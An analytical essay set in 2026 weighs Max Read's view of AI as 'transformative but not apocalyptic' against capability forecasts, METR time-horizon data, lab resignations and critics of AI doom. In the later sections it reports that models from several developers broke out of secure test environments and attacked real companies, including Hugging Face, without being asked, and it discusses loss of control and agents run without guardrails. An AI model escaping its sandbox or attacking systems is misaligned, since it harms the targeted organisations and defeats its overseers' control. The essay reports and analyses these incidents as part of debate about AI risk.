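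Insiders have also underestimated AI progress. The Information reported that Microsoft's executives hardly minded the AGI provision in 2019 because people in the industry regarded AGI as a fantasy. In 2026, according to Axios, people at the labs warned that the technology kept improving faster than staff had thought possible. Forecasters who have erred in both directions should give wide ranges, and their record is no reason to assume that AGI will come later than they say. The two to three years that Klein's sources gave will end between March 2027 and March 2028, so their forecast can't be called wrong yet.

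### An "eschatological product announcement"

Read objects most to the way the idea of AGI squeezes a long process into a single moment. AI is already changing workplaces and politics, and existing institutions shape how. Talk of AGI instead has everyone "anxiously awaiting a kind of eschatological product announcement", as if people must prepare at all costs before it arrives and will no longer be in control afterward. He says this urgency serves only those who profit from it. In the CJR interview, he compared the popular idea of AGI to Dr. Frankenstein throwing the switch. He wanted journalists to watch what was already happening, and said that a small number of bosses would decide whether AI replaced people's jobs and that the press could still influence them.

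Read is surely right that there will be no single day when everyone agrees AGI has arrived, but a gradual process can still pass a point of no return. Cod off Newfoundland declined for years before the stock collapsed, and when Canada closed the fishery in 1992, the fish did not come back for decades. The closure came too late, whether or not anyone could identify the exact day the stock passed that point. Yudkowsky and Soares fear such a threshold, past which people can no longer correct a mistake.

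People who expect a threshold have also acted on that expectation. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of the leading labs signed a letter asking for tools to slow the automation of AI research, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026).

Read's phrase "at all costs" fits the companies better. Nolan was reporting the resignation of Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no rival would be as careful. Believing that the race has a finish line gives a company a reason to speed up, even if its staff are frightened. Read doesn't share Coxon's view that the danger is real, but they see much the same harm in treating AI as something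 to reach before anyone else.

### How far Read calls doom marketing

In 2023, Read called fear of extinction "great marketing", while allowing that some people were sincere about it. He does not call it a sales pitch in either of these texts. In 2025 he criticizes talk of AGI, which he says helps companies raise money, and he mentions an "apocalyptic science-fiction singularity" only as one of the things people mean by AGI.

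The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna go much further in their book *The AI Con* (2025). Religion News Service's *The grim satisfaction of AI doomsaying* quotes a passage in which they write, "Scratch a Doomer and find a Booster". They grant that some signatories of public statements on AI risk are sincere, but say that for others the danger is "a splashy way to hype their power". They say these others want investment in their own companies, as with Musk and Altman, or money for their own research centers, as with Malo Bourgon. They also say that nearly all doomers think AI development is a net good.

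That describes Altman well enough, but it fits Bourgon poorly. Bourgon runs MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, which advocates a halt to the development of advanced AI. MIRI does need donors, and donors give more when they are afraid, but the same is true of cancer charities.

The journalist Adam Becker writes that people who predict destruction by superintelligence "serve the same interests" as those who predict salvation, because both make the technology look all-powerful. His claim doesn't depend on anyone's motives. Advertisers also seem to see value in making AI look powerful. Religion News Service describes a Super Bowl commercial in which Amazon's Alexa+ kills the actor Chris Hemsworth in several ways before viewers learn that the ad is for Alexa+.

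Karen Hao, who co-reported The Atlantic's account of the effigy Sutskever burned, is closer to Read. Hendrix (2023) interviewed her for *The Saga at OpenAI* within a day of Altman's return, and suggested that the drama was "a marketing boost" for the company. Hao described two groups of believers. When ChatGPT reached 100 million users, one group saw a business, and the other saw proof that AI was dangerous and its development should slow down. She said many people at OpenAI "genuinely believe" they are building something that will shape civilization.

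Hao objected to how few people were making the decisions. She thought Washington relied too heavily on the companies for advice, and that this was why Biden's executive order on AI had worries about existential risk "stapled on" to sensible rules about testing and discrimination. Her objection would hold even if everyone at OpenAI were sincere. That makes it stronger than Bender and Hanna's, which depends on many of the doomers deliberately deceiving people.

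Skeptics can have a financial interest in the debate too, though that doesn't make Read's criticism of AGI wrong. Camille Bromley, who interviewed Read for CJR, wondered whether journalists doubt AI because they don't want it to replace them. Read answered that many writers and illustrators do oppose AI to protect their livelihoods. He also had a personal grievance, because the owner of New York magazine had licensed its articles to OpenAI and would not let him exclude his, though he guessed that his piece was worth only $5 to $50 to OpenAI.

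### Coxon and Hubinger

Coxon resigned on September 8, 2026. He wrote on X that AI's own developers "earnestly believe" it may kill everyone before the decade is out, and added, "This is not a marketing stunt." He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he said in Axios' *Scoop*. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he kept some financial interest in the industry's success, but few people would give up stock in one of the world's most valuable startups for a stunt.

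The blogger paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that skeptics found signs of planning. The Wall Street Journal published an exclusive quoting Coxon 18 minutes before his posts went up. The timing shows that he wanted attention, as anyone with an urgent warning would.

Coxon also wrote that many executives tone down their language in public "to sound sensible" but "express fear privately". If they were using fear as a sales pitch, they would play it up in public. Outsiders can't check what was said in private, but two people still at the company publicly backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10 percent. He added that the company had no plan yet for aligning a superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Axios reported that Samuel Marks, who leads another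 of its research teams, wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

Critics responded with the charges Read had made in 2023, that such talk promotes the labs and invites regulation in their favor. The timing helped their case. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June, at a valuation that could approach $2 trillion, according to Nolan. Hubinger and Marks presumably stood to gain more from the listing than Coxon did. Still, saying that the company doesn't know how to control what it is building is a risky way for an employee to try to raise its share price.

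Amodei's response fits their account better. He told CNN that he agreed with Coxon "much more than I disagree with him". Coxon had written that the remedy might have to include a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei had just published a plan to pace development without halting training. In paddo's view, Amodei's agreement "cost nothing and changed nothing". Even if Amodei is entirely sincere, his company can gain a reputation for candor while it continues building.

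Whether any of them is right is a separate question from whether they profit. A roofer who tells a homeowner that her roof is about to fall in will earn money if she believes him. He may be sincere but mistaken, or he may be lying to get the job and the roof may fall in anyway, so she has to have somebody inspect it.

Hubinger's 10 percent is a personal estimate, and agreement inside Anthropic supports it less than it seems to. Huamani (2026) recalls in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development* that the founders left OpenAI to start the company in 2021 and have always presented it as the more safety-minded lab. Such a company attracts people who were already worried before they applied. A 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by the research group AI Impacts also collected guesses, but it is better evidence that the fear is not peculiar to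 one firm. Nolan reports that the typical respondent gave a 5 percent chance of extinction or something similarly bad, and 10 percent when the question was about losing control of advanced AI.

Marks offered firmer evidence, pointing to models from several developers that had recently hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies without being asked to. In one incident that summer, models attacked the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. These incidents happened regardless of what anyone stood to gain by talking about them. They are good evidence that training does not reliably produce the behavior developers intend, but much weaker evidence that a future system could defeat everyone who tried to stop it.

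## AI as transformative but not apocalyptic, and how that forecast has held up

In two essays, from August 2025 and February 2026, Read describes what he expects instead of doom. Both followed product releases that had changed how people talked about AI, and contain claims that readers can now check.

### Normal, in a bad way

Before OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, there were rumors that the model would reach AGI or come close. Read thought it was "a pretty normal upgrade", and he explained what he meant by normal in *A.I. as normal technology (derogatory)*.

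Read took the word from *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 paper by Narayanan and Kapoor. Two years earlier, he had recommended their response to the pause letter. They see AI as a tool that people "can and should remain in control of", and they think this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. Read found the argument convincing and said events were supporting it. He was already close to this view in March, when he complained that talk of AGI kept people from treating AI as "a normal technological development".

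He then used the word in a darker sense. GPT-5 was less fawning than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and people who had come to treat GPT-4o as a friend or lover grieved in public. One wrote that the new version felt like "a taxidermy of him". Read didn't think this was acceptable, but he pointed out that Silicon Valley had been selling addictive products for almost two decades. He used the writer Kelly Hayes's phrase "fostering dependence" to describe what OpenAI and Meta have in common. Meta wants hours of attention to sell to advertisers, and OpenAI wants subscribers who can't do without its chatbot. Even OpenAI's new reminders to take a break resembled Instagram's. Reuters had just published extracts from a Meta policy document that allowed its chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meanwhile, Altman was telling an interviewer that a 2035 graduate might leave on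 a mission to explore the solar system. Read could easily see how the Facebook of 2015 had led to Meta's chatbot rules, but he couldn't see how those rules would lead to jobs in space.

Read's account of the business is persuasive, but evidence about how companies make money from AI doesn't settle Narayanan and Kapoor's claim about whether people can keep control of it, because a company can sell a dangerous product in an ordinary way.

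The GPT-4o episode is even some evidence against the claim about control. OpenAI withdrew the model, users protested, and within days the company brought it back, though it could technically have left the model off. The resistance came from customers who were fond of the model, whereas people who discuss shutting down a misbehaving AI tend to imagine the machine resisting. Read used the episode to make a different point, but it is a good example of how hard it can be to switch something off.

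### The pandemic comparison

In February 2026, the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer published an essay called "Something Big Is Happening" on X. He compared the moment to February 2020, when a few people were talking about a virus overseas and most weren't paying attention. He warned that no work done on a computer was safe "in the medium term". The essay got 75 million views, by X's count.

Read replied in *A.I.'s pandemic moment*, although he said he had "neither the interest nor the ability" to address the substance of Shumer's claims. He advised readers not to change their careers or finances because of something they read on X, then discussed what the success of Shumer's essay showed about the mood.

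Read called the tools behind the excitement, Anthropic's Claude Code and Claude Cowork, "extremely cool and impressive". Both are agents, programs that plan and carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Read can't really code, but he had one of them build a widget that assembles his weekly roundup, saving him about ten minutes a week. He thought these were the first popular language-model products whose most obvious use was something other than producing slop.

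AI enthusiasts who had talked about AGI a year earlier were now comparing AI to Covid, which everyone had lived through and which left the world worse but recognizable. Read took this as a sign that "the range of credible futures is narrowing" from both ends. He heard less about an existential singularity and met fewer people who dismissed AI as a scam. He compared opinion to a pendulum that swings less widely each time, and thought it was settling on the view that AI is "transformative but not apocalyptic". He thought deindustrialization and the internet were better comparisons than Covid because they unfolded over decades and their clearest effects were social and political. Neither had a "day of judgment" on which one side had to admit it was wrong, and he didn't expect AI to have one.

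Read's interpretation leaves out the part of the metaphor Shumer relied on. In February 2020 there were few cases, but the number was doubling, so people who judged the danger by what they had seen so far badly underestimated it. Whether AI is at a similar point depends on how fast it is improving and where that leads, which can't be settled by the choice of metaphor on X.

### Capability

In March 2025 Read wrote that evidence was gathering that "progress on improving capability is slowing." The same month, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a way to measure that progress in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025). The researchers timed skilled people on a set of tasks and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's time horizon is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

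The best horizon was then about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that public models had reached up to 27 hours by November 2026. That is nearly five doublings in 20 months. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated that the long-run doubling time had been around 210 days. At that rate the horizon would have reached only seven or eight hours, and a slowdown would have left it lower still.

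The exact hours are less reliable than the trend. METR based its newest figure on harder tasks than its old one, and few people have been timed on very long jobs. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as those that take 30, so some early gains looked bigger than they were. The gains since March 2025 are above that range.

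Read's assessment of GPT-5 itself was better supported. Greenblatt, writing the same month, had thought an eight-hour horizon possible by then but saw no very large jumps. However, he also found that the horizon had been doubling about every 135 days in 2025, faster than the year before. An ordinary upgrade is compatible with rapid progress if upgrades keep coming. Read seems to have accepted this by February 2026, when he wrote that AI had advanced "by basically any metric". That piece quoted his March 2025 essay at length but left out the sentence about a slowdown.

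His expectation that agents would run into practical limits has held up better. The gains METR measures are clearest where a computer can check the answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the results useful, and that the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. Extrapolating from benchmark scores, he got a time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, at 80 percent reliability, but his ratios imply about 12 minutes for real work at OpenAI and 9 at Google. If he is right, agents are far less dependable at work than the charts suggest, but they can still be improving,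 and even OpenAI's internal figure rose between June and October.

### The forecasters' reversal

Read's "normal" future most directly contradicts *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) published a month after his remark about a slowdown. In it, companies use AI to speed up AI research, the improved systems speed it up further, and superintelligence arrives within about a year of AI taking over the coding. Humanity loses control in one of the two endings. Kokotajlo and his colleagues considered 2027 the most likely single year for AGI, though their median dates were later.

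In the month Read wrote his pandemic essay, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65 percent of the pace in the AI 2027 scenario. So Read's sense that the wilder predictions were losing ground had some support from the people who had made them.

By April 2026, however, Kokotajlo had moved his date for AI that makes human programmers dispensable from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that, barring a deliberate slowdown, they all expected 2027 to bring AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers. They put the chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 at 35 to 65 percent.

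METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) changed their minds most. METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues converted this into a speedup of 1.7 times from AI alone. Three months earlier, the most aggressive version of their own model had implied a less than 4 percent chance of reaching that speedup by November.

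This is weaker support than the headline dates suggest. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. A model that was so wrong in August may be wrong again, in either direction. Still, Read had pictured a pendulum coming to rest, and nine months later some of the best-known forecasters had moved back beyond their original positions.

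Less dramatic forecasts have done well. In January 2026 the researcher Ajeya Cotra guessed that the horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March a new model had reached 12 hours, and she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that her forecast was much too conservative. METR's figure of 27 hours, though measured on different tasks, is close to her original guess.

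### Public debate

Read was right in February 2026 that people were hearing less about extinction. That month Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic's safeguards team, warning that "the world is in peril". His post drew roughly a million views, according to Lichtenberg (2026) in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*. Shumer's essay about jobs drew 75 times as many.

Then Coxon resigned in September, warning about extinction, and his post passed 100 million views within days. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. Merchant (2026), in *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, described getting questions about human extinction from people who don't usually talk much about AI. Merchant is as skeptical of the idea as Read is. Read had now seen extinction talk fading twice, in 2023 and in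 2026, and both times it came back.

Lichtenberg warns against treating Coxon's reach as evidence that he is correct. He cites the availability cascade, in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it, whether or not it is true. The same caution applies to Read's essay, since the quiet of February didn't make extinction less likely any more than a hundred million views in September made it more likely.

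Read also predicted that the enthusiasm of early 2026 would "bottom out later this year or early next", as people discovered the limits of agents and got used to them. That period has not ended, and he did not say how to measure enthusiasm to test the prediction. Investors were still enthusiastic in November, when Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting mentioned Anthropic's recent "blockbuster IPO".

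The wider public had soured, but for other reasons. Lichtenberg reports that, according to trackers, majority opposition to data centers dates to February and March 2026, almost exactly when Read was writing. In a later Reuters/Ipsos survey, 64 percent said it was not a good thing to build data centers rapidly, and 77 percent worried about electricity rates. People can worry about electricity rates without being disappointed in products like Claude Cowork. The people questioning Merchant were afraid that AI would become too powerful, which is also different from the disappointment that Read predicted.

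It is unclear how Read would explain this, because the record used here ends in spring 2026. He announced his move to Patreon on May 13, in his last Substack post, and no later statement by him about AI has turned up. He may well have written about Coxon for his Patreon subscribers.

### Extinction

Read's forecast that AI will not be apocalyptic has held so far, but this is weak evidence that he is right, because most people who fear extinction from AI also did not expect it by the end of 2026.

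Read's claim that no day of vindication will come has a similar weakness. It is a sensible reply to skeptics who are waiting for a market crash to expose AI as a sham, but not to Yudkowsky and Soares. If they are right, nobody will be alive to admit it, so both sides predict that no such day will come.

Max Read's historical comparisons can't rule out an existential catastrophe. Deindustrialization and the internet show that a technology can transform society slowly, without a single turning point. But every available precedent is a change that humanity survived, and that would be true however dangerous the next one was.

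METR's figures don't prove the doomers right. A 27-hour horizon measures how much work a model can do, but it is little evidence of what the model would do if nobody could stop it. Read's mistake about the slowdown still matters, because if alignment is as hard as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, faster progress leaves less time to solve it.

### Where other critics find their reasons

Narayanan and Kapoor support the "not apocalyptic" half of Read's view by arguing that powerful technologies spread slowly because organizations have to rebuild themselves around them. Air traffic control, for example, still relies in many places on mid-twentieth-century equipment. By the same reasoning, they think AI that improves itself won't produce superintelligence, because building and deploying powerful systems both face "external bottlenecks" that better technical design can't remove. They also doubt that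 a superintelligence would predict events much better than trained human forecasters, which would limit its ability to outmaneuver people.

The argument is strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for AI companies, which can adopt their own products as soon as they work. If METR is roughly right about Anthropic, AI is already speeding up AI research, the activity that matters most to a self-improving system, while organizations in the rest of the economy are still discussing how to use it. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that research also needs chips, experiments and data from the outside world, and that doubling its pace is still well short of an intelligence explosion.

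Read borrows the part about adoption, writing in February that fantasies about AI are meeting "institutions and inertia, markets and budgets, jobs and people". He endorses the part about control in one sentence but never argues for it, and he doesn't use the case against self-improvement.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, responded to Coxon's resignation by denying that the labs can build the superintelligence they fear. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he says that nobody knows how to make one, that it may be impossible, and that enlarging language models won't be nearly enough. He calls self-improvement a trope that futurists have been peddling since the 1960s.

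Newport does see a danger, and he describes it more precisely than Read has. He explains in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that an agent is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. Millions of programmers use such agents without much trouble. The danger arises when a company gives an agent hacking tools, removes the model's guardrails, puts few limits on what the agent may execute, and leaves it running for days. Newport blames this combination for the attacks on Hugging Face, and thinks the labs could abandon it with almost no loss of revenue.

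That last claim looks optimistic, since customers also pay for agents that work a long time without supervision, and Read himself praised Claude Cowork for needing so little of it. Newport also offers little argument for his limit on what the labs can build. METR's estimate, published two months later, is uncertain and heavily redacted, but it makes self-improvement harder to dismiss as an old trope.

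Like Newport, Read sees the labs' beliefs as a kind of religion, but he sets no such limit. In February he wrote that the technology had "a much greater claim" to the name AGI than a year before. His position is more durable than Newport's because rapid progress doesn't refute it, but it lacks Newport's explanation of why everyone will survive.

The political scientist Henry Farrell rejects the choice between doom and normality. He argues in Programmable Mutter's *Understanding AI as a social technology* that language models belong in the same category as markets and bureaucracies, which also process more information than any person could and make it usable. A price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know, and a language model does something similar with what people have written. Following the statistician Cosma Shalizi, Farrell suggests that a "Slow Singularity" has been under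 way since the Industrial Revolution. He argues that new technology spreads slowly, partly because people fight over who will benefit.

This is the closest match for Read's February essay, in which he looks for effects that are "social, political, and qualitative". There is little sign that he got the idea from Farrell, whom neither essay mentions. The one direct link is a different Farrell essay, listed in the notes to the March 2025 Read Max podcast episode *what if a i is just more surveillance* among the things Read and his guest discussed.

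Farrell's comparison of AI to markets and bureaucracies is less comforting than it may sound. He describes them as vast machinery that cannot care whether it crushes the powerless, and Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AI to kill people out of indifference, not malice. People have sometimes managed to restrain markets and bureaucracies, which depend on humans to carry out their decisions, but an AI agent that can act for itself depends on humans less.
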